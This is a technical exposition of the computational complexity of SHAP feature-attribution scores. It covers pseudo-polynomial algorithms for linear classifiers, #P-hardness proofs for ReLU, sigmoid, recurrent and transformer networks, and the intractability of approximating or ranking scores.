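Models with 8-bit weights usually store each weight as a whole number between −128 and 127, multiplied by a shared scale factor. Dividing the weights and threshold by this factor makes the weights whole numbers. The threshold may become a fraction, but only which two whole numbers it lies between matters. With $n$ features, $W$ is at most $128n$, so the table takes at most about $128n^3$ updates. Computing exact scores for linear classifiers with such weights and binary features therefore takes polynomial time.

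The cost for 100 features rises quickly with the number of bits:

| Weight format | Largest whole number | Table updates, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers | 128 | about $10^8$ |
| 16-bit integers | 32,768 | about $3\times10^{10}$ |
| 32-bit integers | about 2.1 billion | about $2\times10^{15}$ |
| 32-bit floating point, sizes from 1/1,024 to 1 | about 8.6 billion | about $9\times10^{15}$ |

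A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits and a separate exponent. Weights between 1/1,024 and 1 are all multiples of $2^{-33}$, so in those units they are whole numbers up to $2^{33}$. Covering the format's full range takes whole numbers of up to 277 bits. Any fixed format limits the weights and so makes the running time polynomial in $n$, but a polynomial with a factor of $2^{277}$ is of no practical use.

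With few features, SHAP scores for a linear classifier can be computed quickly even if its weights are very large. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm by Chan and Darwiche that converts any linear classifier on $n$ binary features into a decision diagram in time of order $n2^{n/2}$, which is about a million for 30 features. The diagram tests the features in a fixed order and merges partial inputs when the decision depends on the remaining features in the same way. It is a deterministic and decomposable circuit, so SHAP scores can be computed from it in time polynomial in its size.

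The computation can also stay tractable with very large weights if there are only a few distinct ones. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the Banzhaf index in games with a bounded number of distinct weights. This index measures how often a player is decisive when all coalitions are equally likely. The same idea works for the Shapley-Shubik index. If 50 features share one very large weight and 50 share another, a coalition's size and total weight depend only on how many features of each kind it contains, which gives 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations.

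### What rounding does to the scores

Rounding the weights makes the table smaller, but the scores are then exact for the rounded classifier, not the original. This doesn't matter if the rounded classifier is the one in use. Otherwise the scores can change a lot. In the earlier voting game with weights 10, 10 and 1 and quota 11, each player has an index of 1/3. Rounding the weights to the nearest ten gives 10, 10 and 0, and the indices become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

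Rounding often has little effect on accuracy. Shi and colleagues trained a single neuron with 256 binary inputs to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then compiled it into a decision diagram in time of order $nW$. The neuron classified 98.6% of test images correctly with two digits of precision in the weights, and about 97.8% with one digit. The diagram's size grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

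High accuracy on test images does not guarantee accurate SHAP scores, because the scores average over many inputs that look nothing like those images. In a related setting, *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* reports that rounding the weights to eight levels changed the ranking of training points by Shapley value.

For logistic output, if rounding changes each weight by at most $d$, the log-odds of any input change by at most $nd$. The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4, so every probability, and therefore every coalition value, changes by at most $nd/4$. A SHAP score averages differences between two coalition values, so it changes by at most $nd/2$. With 100 features, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.0004 keeps every score within 0.01 of its exact value. If no weight exceeds 2 in absolute value, the table then needs about $5\times10^9$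 updates per feature.

This does not contradict the hardness proof, which requires the average output to within about $1/2^{n+3}$. Rounding finely enough to reach that precision would make the number of columns grow exponentially with $n$.

No such limit exists for labels, because a small change in the sum can flip a label at the threshold. However, the table can be used to bound the error in a score. Only inputs whose rounded sum lies within $nd$ of the threshold can change their label, so adding up their probabilities for each coalition size, with the Shapley weights, gives an upper bound on the error. The bound is useful when few inputs fall near the threshold.

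### Hardness without large numbers

The hardness of DNF and CNF formulas does not depend on large numbers, because the formulas contain none. The uniform distribution, for which the scores are already hard to compute, adds only the probability 1/2. Writing numbers in unary leaves these instances unchanged, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for them would be a polynomial one.

The table works for linear classifiers because a single number, the running sum, captures how the features already processed can affect the output. A formula may have no such summary. If we set a, b and c first in "(a OR d) AND (b OR e) AND (c OR f)", each of their eight settings leaves a different condition on d, e and f. With $k$ such clauses, there are $2^k$ conditions. Processing the variables in the order a, d, b, e, c, f avoids the problem here. But if a polynomial-time method could find an order that kept the number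 of conditions small for every monotone 2CNF formula, we could solve a #P-hard counting problem in polynomial time.

Combining many linear classifiers makes the problem hard again, even when each one is simple. The term "a AND b" is a linear classifier with weights 1 and 1 and threshold 2, and Bassan and colleagues show how to turn any DNF formula into a vote among such classifiers. They conclude that computing SHAP scores for these ensembles is #P-hard even with all weights in unary, and the same is true of some neural networks with small weights. A table for two classifiers would need a column for every pair of sums, and each further classifier would multiply the number of columns.

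## How do the proofs extend to ReLU and other neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies a fixed activation function. Two common activation functions are the logistic function, or sigmoid, and the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Exact SHAP scores are #P-hard to compute for networks that use either function. For ReLU networks, the proof needs only two layers of neurons, and every weight can be −1.

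### Sigmoid networks

A sigmoid network with one neuron is a logistic regression model. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that computing SHAP scores for sigmoid networks is #P-hard, because an algorithm that works for all sigmoid networks must also work for logistic regression.

Computing exact Shapley explanations is still hard when a network has more layers. The logistic model built from a number-partitioning problem has an output $h$ that is always close to 0 or 1. Suppose a second neuron takes $h$ as input and computes $\sigma(M(h-\tfrac12))$. If $M$ is large enough, this output is also close enough to 0 or 1 that we can recover the number of equal splits from its average by rounding. Repeating this step gives a hard network of any depth.

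The weights in these networks come from number partitioning and can have many digits, so this proof doesn't settle whether exact Shapley explanations are easier to compute when the weights are small. A different construction shows that computing them is still hard with small weights.

### Writing a formula as a ReLU network

The identity that turns SHAP scores into a count holds for any function that outputs only 0 or 1 on binary inputs. Counting the inputs that satisfy a CNF formula is #P-hard, so writing each formula as a small ReLU network is enough to prove hardness for these networks.

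The network has one hidden neuron for each clause. A plain variable $x$ contributes $x$ to the neuron's sum and a negated variable contributes $1-x$, so a true literal always counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The neuron for clause $C_j$ computes

$$u_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1-\sum_{\ell\in C_j}\ell\Bigr).$$

If at least one literal is true, the sum is 1 or more and $u_j=0$. If all of them are false, $u_j=1$. Each hidden neuron thus signals a violated clause, and the output neuron checks that there are none:

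$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(1-\sum_j u_j\Bigr).$$

The output is 1 when no clause fails and 0 when one or more do.

For "(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c)", the hidden neurons are $u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ and $u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-c)$.

| a, b, c | First clause neuron | Second clause neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
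| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network accepts 4 of the 8 inputs. For the input (1,1,1) under the uniform distribution, the SHAP scores of a, b and c are 0, 1/8 and 3/8. They sum to 1/2, so the identity gives 8(1 − 1/2) = 4 accepted inputs.

The network's output depends on a even though the score for a is zero. Switching a on turns the output on when b = 0 and c = 1, and turns it off when b = 1 and c = 0. These effects cancel in the average over coalitions.

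Researchers who verify networks use similar constructions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs that make a network violate a safety requirement is #P-complete. The proof builds on an earlier reduction by Guy Katz and colleagues and turns a formula with three literals per clause into a ReLU network.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) correctly states that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard for general neural networks, and cites three papers in support. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this for sigmoid networks. For ReLU networks, it follows from combining the counting identity of Arenas and colleagues with a formula-to-network construction like the one above.

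### Small weights and few layers are not enough

The weights in this network are 1 and −1, and a clause neuron's bias is 1 minus the number of negated literals in the clause. Monotone 2CNF formulas, whose satisfying assignments are also #P-hard to count, give a simpler network in which every weight is −1, every bias is 1, and each hidden neuron has two input features. A pseudo-polynomial algorithm for SHAP on ReLU networks would run in polynomial time on these instances, so no such algorithm exists unless FP equals #P.

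A table of partial sums fails here, as it does for votes among linear classifiers, because it would need a separate sum for each hidden neuron.

Sigmoid neurons can imitate the same network. If $t$ is the number of true literals in a clause, the neuron $\sigma(m(t-\tfrac12))$ is close to 1 when the clause holds and close to 0 when it fails. With $k$ clauses, an output neuron that computes

$$\sigma\Bigl(M\bigl(\textstyle\sum_j h_j-k+\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr)$$

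from the clause neurons $h_j$ is close to 1 only if all the clauses hold. The factor $m$ has to grow only with the logarithm of $k$, and $M$ in proportion to the number of features. Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are therefore hard even without long weights.

In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) extend the hardness result to binarized networks, where every weight and every neuron's output is 1 or −1. They take a formula with three literals per clause and again assign one hidden neuron to each clause. A true literal adds 1 to the neuron's sum and a false one adds −1. The sum is −3 if the clause fails and at least −1 if it holds, so a bias of 3/2 makes the total positive exactly when the clause holds. The output neuron outputs 1 only if all the hidden neurons do. SHAP is therefore #P-hard for binarized networks with a single hidden layer, although they also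 give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks of fixed width.

### One hidden layer with a linear output

Removing the activation function from the output neuron makes the problem easier. SHAP is linear, meaning that the scores of a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of the functions' scores. This holds because coalition values are averages and the Shapley formula only adds and subtracts them with fixed weights. Consider a network with $H$ hidden neurons and the output

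$$f(x)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{H}v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_j+w_j\cdot x).$$

A feature's score for $f$ is the sum of its scores for the individual neurons, each multiplied by $v_j$, and the constant $b$ contributes nothing. Each neuron depends on the input only through one weighted sum. So if the features are binary and independent and the weights $w_j$ are small whole numbers, the table of partial sums gives the neuron's scores in polynomial time. With 100 features and 8-bit weights, this takes about $10^8$ updates per feature for one neuron and about $10^{11}$ for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

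This method gives the scores in the first example. Its two clauses never fail together, because the first can fail only when a = 0 and the second only when a = 1. The output ReLU therefore has no effect, and $y=1-u_1-u_2$ on every input. On (1,1,1), both literals of "a OR b" are true, so a and b get 1/8 each, as in the first worked example of "x1 OR x2". In "NOT a OR c", the first literal is false and the second is true, so a gets −1/8 and c gets 3/8. Adding the scores from the two clauses gives 0 for a, 1/8 for b and 3/8 for c.

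Both clauses of "(a OR b) AND (b OR c)" are false on the input (0,0,0), so the Shapley scores depend on whether the output neuron has an activation function.

| Feature | Linear output | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| b | 1/4 | 5/24 |
| c | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Total | 1/2 | 3/8 |

The linear output is 1 minus the number of violated clauses. Its average depends only on how often each clause is violated, which is easy to compute one clause at a time. The average ReLU output depends on how often no clause is violated, and computing that requires knowing how the violations overlap.

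With long weights, even the linear version is hard. Let $s$ be the sum of a subset of whole numbers whose total is $2c$, and consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-c+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-c-1).$$

This equals 1 when $s=c$ and 0 for every other whole number $s$. A network with three hidden neurons can compute it, and the network's average output is the share of subsets that split the numbers equally. For (1,2,3) the average is 2/8. As with linear classifiers, exact Shapley explanations of networks with one hidden layer and a linear output are thus hard to compute when the weights are long and easy when they are short.

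Adding a second hidden layer removes this exception, because the output neuron of the formula network can become a neuron in that layer and pass its value on unchanged. Thresholding the output of a one-hidden-layer network also removes it, because a rule that outputs "yes" when the number of violated clauses is below 1/2 accepts exactly the satisfying inputs.

Shapley scores for a classifier with one hidden layer can be easy or hard to compute, depending on whether the user explains its log-odds or its probability. If the output neuron is a sigmoid, the log-odds are a linear output, and their scores are easy to compute when the hidden weights are small. The probability scores are #P-hard to compute because $\sigma(M(\tfrac12-\sum_j u_j))$ is close to 1 only on satisfying inputs.

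### Tree ensembles that predict numbers or classes

Tree ensembles for regression and for classification differ in difficulty for the same reason. A regression ensemble outputs a weighted sum of its trees' values, so linearity reduces the problem to single trees. Each input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so under a product distribution the tree's average output is the sum, over its leaves, of the leaf's value times the probability of reaching it. Van den Broeck and colleagues use this to show that additive tree ensembles are among the easy models.

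Marzouk and colleagues extend the result to dependent features. They convert each tree into a weighted automaton, a model that reads the features one by one and multiplies by a matrix for each. The sum of these automata is also a weighted automaton, and its interventional and baseline scores can be computed in polynomial time even when the data come from a hidden Markov model.

Marzouk and colleagues encode a CNF formula in the majority vote of a tree ensemble classifier. For a formula with $m$ clauses, they add a feature $d$ and build $2m-1$ trees. Each of the first $m$ trees votes 1 if its clause holds and $d=1$. The other $m-1$ trees always vote 0. A majority needs $m$ votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if every clause holds and $d=1$.

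The formula "(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c)" needs three trees. Under baseline SHAP with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference, adding the fourth feature, $d$, to a coalition changes the output from 0 to 1 when the features already in the coalition form a satisfying assignment. This happens for {b}, {b,c}, {a,c} and {a,b,c}, which have Shapley weights of 1/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the score of $d$ is 1/2. For an unsatisfiable formula the score would be 0, so deciding whether a baseline score is above 0 is NP-hard for tree ensemble classifiers.

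Under the uniform distribution, the same ensemble accepts as many inputs as the formula has satisfying assignments. The interventional scores are therefore #P-hard.

This distinction applies to random forests. Shapley scores are easy to compute exactly for a forest that averages its trees' probabilities, because it counts as a regression ensemble, but hard for one that reports the majority class.

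The gap is milder for neural additive models. *Additive Models Explained* proves that when each feature has few possible values, even the Shapley scores of the thresholded label can be computed in pseudo-polynomial time. Small weights help here because each component reads only its own feature, unlike the hidden neurons in the formula network, which share features. A single running sum therefore summarizes all the features processed so far.

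### Recurrent ReLU networks

Marzouk and colleagues prove that deciding whether an interventional Shapley score exceeds a threshold is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU, even when the features are independent. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state. At each step it multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, adds a vector that depends on the new symbol, and applies ReLU. The features are the positions in the sequence.

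Their proof starts from the closest string problem. Given several strings of length $n$ and a number $k$, the problem is to decide whether some string of length $n$ differs from each of them in at most $k$ positions. For 000, 011 and 101 with $k = 1$, the only solution is 001.

The proof builds a recurrent network that accepts exactly the solutions. For each given string, a chain of neurons counts mismatches with the input string. The network uses the same matrix at every step, so each neuron passes its count to the next, which adds 1 if the new symbol differs from the given string at that position. At the last step, the network subtracts $k$ and applies ReLU, which gives 0 if the input string is within the tolerance and at least 1 otherwise. The output is 1 only if all these results are 0.

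The remaining step is to decide whether the network accepts any string of length $n$, which is known as the emptiness problem. We can do this with the counting identity. In the example, the network accepts one of the eight strings, so under the uniform distribution the scores of the rejected string 000 sum to −1/8. If the network accepted none, the scores would sum to 0. A SHAP solver can therefore decide whether the closest string problem has a solution.

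A small change to the construction proves #P-hardness. Each given string becomes a clause with $r$ literals, a mismatch counts only when a literal is false, and the tolerance becomes $r-1$. The result for a clause is then 1 if all its literals are false and 0 otherwise, as in the clause neuron of the feed-forward network. The recurrent network accepts exactly the satisfying assignments of a CNF formula, so their number can be computed from the scores. All the weights remain small.

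This argument depends on the ReLU. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* proves that interventional scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear recurrent networks, which have no ReLU.

### Baseline SHAP for neural networks

For sigmoid and recurrent ReLU networks, Marzouk and colleagues reduce from the problem of deciding whether a voter in a weighted voting game is a dummy, meaning that their vote never changes the outcome. The input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, so the network has to reproduce the game's payoff. A recurrent ReLU network can do this exactly by adding the weights of the voters in the coalition and comparing the total with the quota, so only dummies have a Shapley score of 0.

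A sigmoid neuron can only approximate the jump from losing to winning. For voters with weights $w_j$ and quota $q$, the reduction uses

$$f(x)=\sigma\Bigl(2\ln\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(\textstyle\sum_j w_jx_j-q+\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The output is at most $\varepsilon$ for losing coalitions and at least $1-\varepsilon$ for winning ones. Adding a dummy voter changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$, so the dummy's score is at most $\varepsilon$. Adding any other voter changes the output by at least $1-2\varepsilon$ for some coalition. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough compared with the smallest Shapley weight, this one change is enough to make that voter's score greater than $\varepsilon$.

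With three voters, $\varepsilon=1/9$ is small enough. For weights (1,2,3) and quota 4, the voter with weight 1 is decisive when it joins the voter with weight 3, and its score is about 0.148. For weights (1,2,2) and the same quota, the voter with weight 1 is a dummy, meaning it is never decisive, and its score is about 0.073. The threshold 1/9 ≈ 0.111 separates the two cases.

The theorem states that no polynomial-time algorithm computes baseline scores for sigmoid networks unless P equals coNP, and that comparing a baseline score with a threshold is coNP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks. The paper's summary table gives the following entries for local SHAP, which explains one input at a time.

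| Model | SHAP version | Independent features | Dataset rows | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble classifier | Baseline | no entry | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble classifier | Interventional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Tree ensemble classifier | Conditional | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Sigmoid network | Baseline | no entry | NTIME-hard | NTIME-hard |
| Sigmoid network | Interventional | NP-hard | NTIME-hard | NP-hard |
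| Sigmoid network | Conditional | NP-hard | no entry | NP-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Baseline | no entry | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Interventional | NP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Conditional | NP-hard | no entry | NP-hard |

"NTIME-hard" is an unusual label, and the statement about P and coNP expresses the result more clearly. In the baseline rows, the distribution matters only for the paper's global version, which averages a feature's scores over many explained inputs.

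The table has no #P-hard entry for either kind of network, so it can't be cited as a source for #P-hardness. For sigmoid networks with independent features, its entry is weaker than the #P-hardness that Van den Broeck and colleagues had already proved.

The table has no row for feed-forward ReLU networks, but replacing the output neuron's bias of 1 with an extra feature $d$ adapts the formula network to baseline SHAP. The output is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-\sum_j u_j)$, which behaves like the tree ensemble with the extra feature. Deciding whether the score of $d$ is above 0 is therefore NP-hard.

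Computing baseline scores for ReLU networks is also #P-hard. Kara and colleagues' result implies the same for DNF formulas with two variables per term, which ReLU networks can represent. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+c-1)$ computes "a AND c". If $t_j$ are the outputs of such neurons, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\sum_j t_j)$ is 1 when at least one term is true and 0 otherwise.

### Continuous inputs

Most of these proofs use binary features, but networks often receive real numbers such as incomes or pixel intensities. This makes little difference for baseline SHAP, which evaluates the network only on inputs that take each feature's value from either the explained input $x$ or the reference $r$. There are at most $2^n$ such inputs, even when the features are real-valued.

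Each mixture corresponds to a binary vector $b$, with $b_i=1$ if feature $i$ comes from $x$. Substituting $r_i+b_i(x_i-r_i)$ for feature $i$ in the first layer turns the network into one with binary inputs. For example, with the input (0.7, 0.2) and the reference (0.5, 0.4), the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z_1-3z_2+1)$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8+0.4b_1+0.6b_2)$. The new network has the same size and the same scores, so baseline SHAP is equally hard with continuous and binary inputs, except that the substituted weights may need more bits.

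The same reasoning applies to interventional SHAP when the distribution is a dataset, because its scores are averages of baseline scores over the rows.

The earlier proofs apply directly to a solver that must handle every product distribution on real numbers, because one such distribution makes each feature 0 or 1 with equal probability. A solver restricted to features spread uniformly between 0 and 1 needs a separate argument, because the formula network no longer checks truth assignments when its inputs are fractional. For example, the network for "(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c)" outputs 1 on (½, ½, ½). The same happens on the all-½ input for every formula with at least two literals in each clause, including formulas that no assignment satisfies.

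One remedy is to round each feature before it reaches the clause neurons. The function

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(K(x-\tfrac12)+\tfrac12\bigr)-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(K(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12\bigr)$$

is 0 below ½ and 1 above it, except on a ramp of width $1/K$ around ½. The probability that any of the $n$ features lands on a ramp is at most $n/K$. With $K=n2^{n+3}$, the average output is within $1/2^{n+3}$ of the share of satisfying assignments, which is close enough to recover their exact number by rounding.

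The slope $K$ has only slightly more than $n$ binary digits, so the reduction takes polynomial time. A chain of about $n$ layers that each double the slope would also work, without long weights. Either the weights or the depth grows with $n$ in these constructions, so this argument does not settle the case of continuous uniform features with both constant depth and small weights.

Marzouk and colleagues also note that their hardness results for neural networks still hold with continuous inputs, but their membership proofs do not. A membership proof shows that a problem belongs to a complexity class, which limits how hard it can be. With continuous inputs, there may be no finite list of inputs to count, and the average output becomes an integral.

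*Additive Models Explained* finds that complexity differs between discrete and continuous inputs for additive models, but not for neural networks, decision trees or tree ensembles. If each feature passes through its own ReLU network, computing even the Shapley scores of the sum becomes #P-complete with continuous inputs. This is because a deep network on a single continuous feature can have exponentially many linear pieces, which can make its average hard to compute. With smooth curves of few pieces in place of the networks, the scores of the sum remain easy to compute, but computing those of a thresholded label is #P-complete.

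### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image. Many of these networks end with fully connected layers, and the hardness result extends to them because they can simulate a fully connected network. Filters that copy a single pixel pass binary inputs through the convolutional layers unchanged, and the fully connected layers can then evaluate a formula. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring pixels, would need a more careful construction.

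Exact Shapley scores can still be computed efficiently for some convolutional networks. If each filter output depends on a fixed number of pixels and the network's output is a weighted sum of these filter outputs, linearity allows us to compute the scores for each filter output separately by brute force and add them with the same weights. In deep networks for image recognition, a single output may depend on thousands of pixels, so this approach is of little practical help.

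Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, process sequences of tokens. In their attention layers, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. Several published complexity results for transformers concern satisfiability, the question of whether a given model accepts at least one input.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, prove that no algorithm can decide whether a transformer from a certain class accepts some input when the input may have any length. If the length is at most $n$, with $n$ written in unary, the problem is NP-complete. A SHAP solver would solve the bounded problem, because the scores under the uniform distribution give the number of accepted inputs of each length. Exact SHAP is therefore NP-hard for this class.

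The proofs by Sälzer and colleagues use hardmax attention, which gives equal weight to the positions with the highest attention score and none to the rest. They say it is unclear whether similar results hold for softmax, the smoother weighting that practical models use. For SHAP, a simple construction works with both. If all attention scores are equal, softmax and hardmax both average over the positions. If each position also stores its own binary token in a separate coordinate and 0 in the others, this average is the whole input divided by $n$. The ReLU layers that follow can then multiply by $n$ and evaluate a CNF formula.

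Exact SHAP is therefore #P-hard for transformers with softmax attention, at least if they have no normalization layers and their internal vectors can get longer as the input does. The second condition limits the result, since a language model uses vectors of the same length for every text.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove an even stronger result in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*: emptiness for transformers with fixed-precision arithmetic is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. This doesn't make SHAP equally hard. The emptiness problem covers inputs of every length, but a SHAP instance fixes the number of features, so brute force over the coalitions always finishes within exponential time.

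## Is it easier to ask for less than the exact score?

That depends on how the user measures the error. For DNF formulas, it is intractable even to decide whether a score is zero, to estimate it within a fixed percentage, or to tell which of two features scores higher. But random sampling can estimate a score to within a fixed amount, such as 0.01, for any model that runs quickly and has outputs between 0 and 1.

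### Testing whether a score is zero

An explanation can leave out a feature whose score is zero. Arenas and colleagues prove that finding such features is intractable for DNF formulas, even under the uniform distribution. They add a new variable x to a DNF formula $\varphi$ to get "$\varphi$ OR x", which is still in DNF, and explain any input with x = 1.

If a coalition includes x, the output is always 1. Otherwise, the output is 0 only if x = 0 and $\varphi$ is false. Adding x to a coalition $S$ therefore raises the expected output by half the share of assignments that make $\varphi$ false, among those that agree with the explained input on $S$.

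This gain is never negative. If $\varphi$ is true under every assignment, all the gains are 0, so the score of x is 0. If some assignment makes $\varphi$ false, x has a positive gain when it joins the empty coalition, so its score is positive. The score of x is therefore 0 exactly when $\varphi$ is always true, which is coNP-complete to decide. A polynomial-time test for whether a score is 0 would imply P = NP.

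For example, "(a AND b) OR NOT a OR NOT b" is always true, so x scores 0. Without "OR NOT b", the formula is false when a = 1 and b = 0. For the input (1,1,1), x then contributes 1/8 when it is added first (weight 1/3) and 1/4 when it is added after a alone (weight 1/6), so its score is 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12.

The argument doesn't work for monotone DNF formulas, because setting every variable to 0 makes them false. If the explained input is all ones, the zero test for these formulas is easy. The features with score 0 are the ones that no longer occur after deleting every term that contains all the variables of another term. In "a OR (a AND b)", this removes b.

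### Within a fixed percentage

An estimate $\hat\phi$ of the true score $\phi$ has a relative error of at most $\varepsilon$ if $|\hat\phi-\phi|\le\varepsilon|\phi|$. If the true score is 0, the estimate must also be 0. If the true score is not 0 and $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the estimate can't be 0. An algorithm that guarantees such an $\varepsilon$ would therefore also solve the zero test.

Arenas and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the score for DNF formulas within any fixed relative error below 100%, even if it uses random numbers and may fail up to a quarter of the time. Always answering 0 already achieves a relative error of 100%. The result holds unless NP equals RP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with no wrong "yes" answers and only a limited chance of a wrong "no". Most complexity theorists believe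 that RP is smaller than NP.

The same obstacle appears in other Shapley problems. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) points out that when a circuit computes a game's payoffs, approximating the players' Shapley values within a constant factor would reveal whether any coalition changes the payoff, which is NP-hard to decide. Kakimura and Terai report that approximating the Shapley-Shubik index within a constant factor is also intractable unless P equals NP. Their result covers baseline SHAP for thresholded linear classifiers.

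### Why approximate counting does not help

These results are surprising because the number of inputs that a DNF formula accepts is easy to approximate. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt, 2026) describes a method that goes back to Karp and Luby in 1983. The method picks a term with probability proportional to the number of inputs it accepts, then picks one of those inputs at random. This guarantees that the formula accepts every sampled input, whereas testing uniformly random inputs might never find an accepted one if there are very few. The method then counts how many terms, $L$, the sampled input satisfies. Since the input could have been picked through any of those $L$ terms, it is counted as $1/L$. The average of $1/L$ over the samples, multiplied by the sum of the terms' separate counts, estimates the number of accepted inputs.

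In "(a AND b) OR c", the first term accepts two inputs and the second accepts four, which gives six equally likely pairs of a term and an input it accepts. Four of the pairs have $L=1$, and the two that contain (1,1,1) have $L=2$. The average of $1/L$ is therefore 5/6, and multiplying it by 6 gives the correct count, 5. With $m$ terms, $1/L$ is never below $1/m$, so a modest number of samples is enough to estimate its average.

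Burkhardt and colleagues ran a faster version on formulas with 100 million variables and 100 million terms. It estimated the share of accepted inputs to within 5%, with 95% confidence, in less than six and a half hours.

This accuracy doesn't carry over to SHAP scores, because the score of x in "$\varphi$ OR x" depends on how many assignments make $\varphi$ false. If all but one of $2^{30}$ assignments make $\varphi$ true, then $2^{30}$ is an excellent estimate of the number that make it true, but subtracting that estimate from the total gives zero, which is useless as an estimate of the number that make it false. The assignments that make $\varphi$ false are the ones that satisfy its negation, which is a CNF formula, and even estimating the number of satisfying assignments of a CNF formula is NP-hard.

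### Scores that count cliques

The proof that uses the zero test does not cover monotone formulas, but Arenas and colleagues prove separately that estimating scores is also intractable for monotone DNF formulas with at most two variables per term. Like the first proof, this one applies to any fixed relative error below 100% under the uniform distribution and assumes that NP differs from RP.

The proof uses cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph where every two nodes share an edge. The empty set and single nodes also count as cliques. Given a graph $G$ with $n$ nodes, the formula $\theta(G)$ has one variable for each node and a term "a AND b" for every pair of nodes without an edge between them. An assignment makes $\theta(G)$ false exactly when the nodes whose variables are 1 form a clique.

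For the input in which every feature is 1, the score of x in "$\theta(G)$ OR x" is therefore a weighted count of cliques:

$$s(G)=\frac{1}{2(n+1)}\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{1}{\binom nk\,2^{\,n-k}}\sum_{|S|=k}c(S),$$

where $c(S)$ is the number of cliques that contain all the nodes in $S$. If a graph has nodes a, b and c and its only edge joins a and b, the formula is "(a AND c) OR (b AND c)". The graph has five cliques: the empty set, the three single nodes and {a, b}. The score of x is 29/192, or about 0.15.

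Even if a graph is guaranteed either to have a clique of $m$ nodes or to have no clique of more than $m/3$ nodes, it is NP-hard to tell which. This follows from the PCP theorem, a central result about the difficulty of approximation. A clique of $m$ nodes contains $2^m$ cliques, counting the empty set and itself, so a graph with a large clique tends to have a high score. However, a graph with only small cliques may contain so many that its score is similar.

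To separate the two cases, the proof replaces every node with $r$ copies and joins these copies to one another and to all copies of the node's neighbours. A clique of $k$ nodes in the original graph then produces $(2^r-1)^k$ cliques in the new graph. With $r=n^2$, this growth outweighs any difference in the number of small cliques.

Suppose the original graph has 10 nodes and $m=6$, so the new graph has 1,000 nodes. If the original graph contains a clique of six nodes, the score of x is at least about $2^{-411}$. If all its cliques have at most two nodes, the score is at most $2^{-591}$. For large enough graphs, an estimate within any fixed percentage would distinguish these cases, which would solve an NP-hard problem.

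Flipping all the bits and negating the formula extends the result to monotone CNF formulas with two variables per clause, and to Horn formulas. It is still an open question whether relative approximation is also intractable when the distribution is a dataset.

### Which of two features scores higher?

A user may only want to rank the features, which requires comparing their scores but not necessarily computing them. Arenas and colleagues show that this comparison is also intractable, even for monotone DNF formulas with at most three variables per term. If a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could decide, with a small chance of error, whether one feature's score is higher than another's, NP would equal RP.

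The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to estimate the clique score $s(G)$. A single formula is enough to compare two graphs $G$ and $H$ on the same nodes:

$$(\theta(H)\wedge x)\vee(\theta(G)\wedge y).$$

Multiplying this out gives terms with three variables. The explained input has x = y = 0 and all other features equal to 1. Fixing x at 0 leaves only the part with $G$, and fixing y at 0 leaves only the part with $H$. The more cliques $G$ has, the less often $\theta(G)$ is true, so the further the expected output falls when x is fixed at 0. The score of y minus the score of x equals $s(G)-s(H)$.

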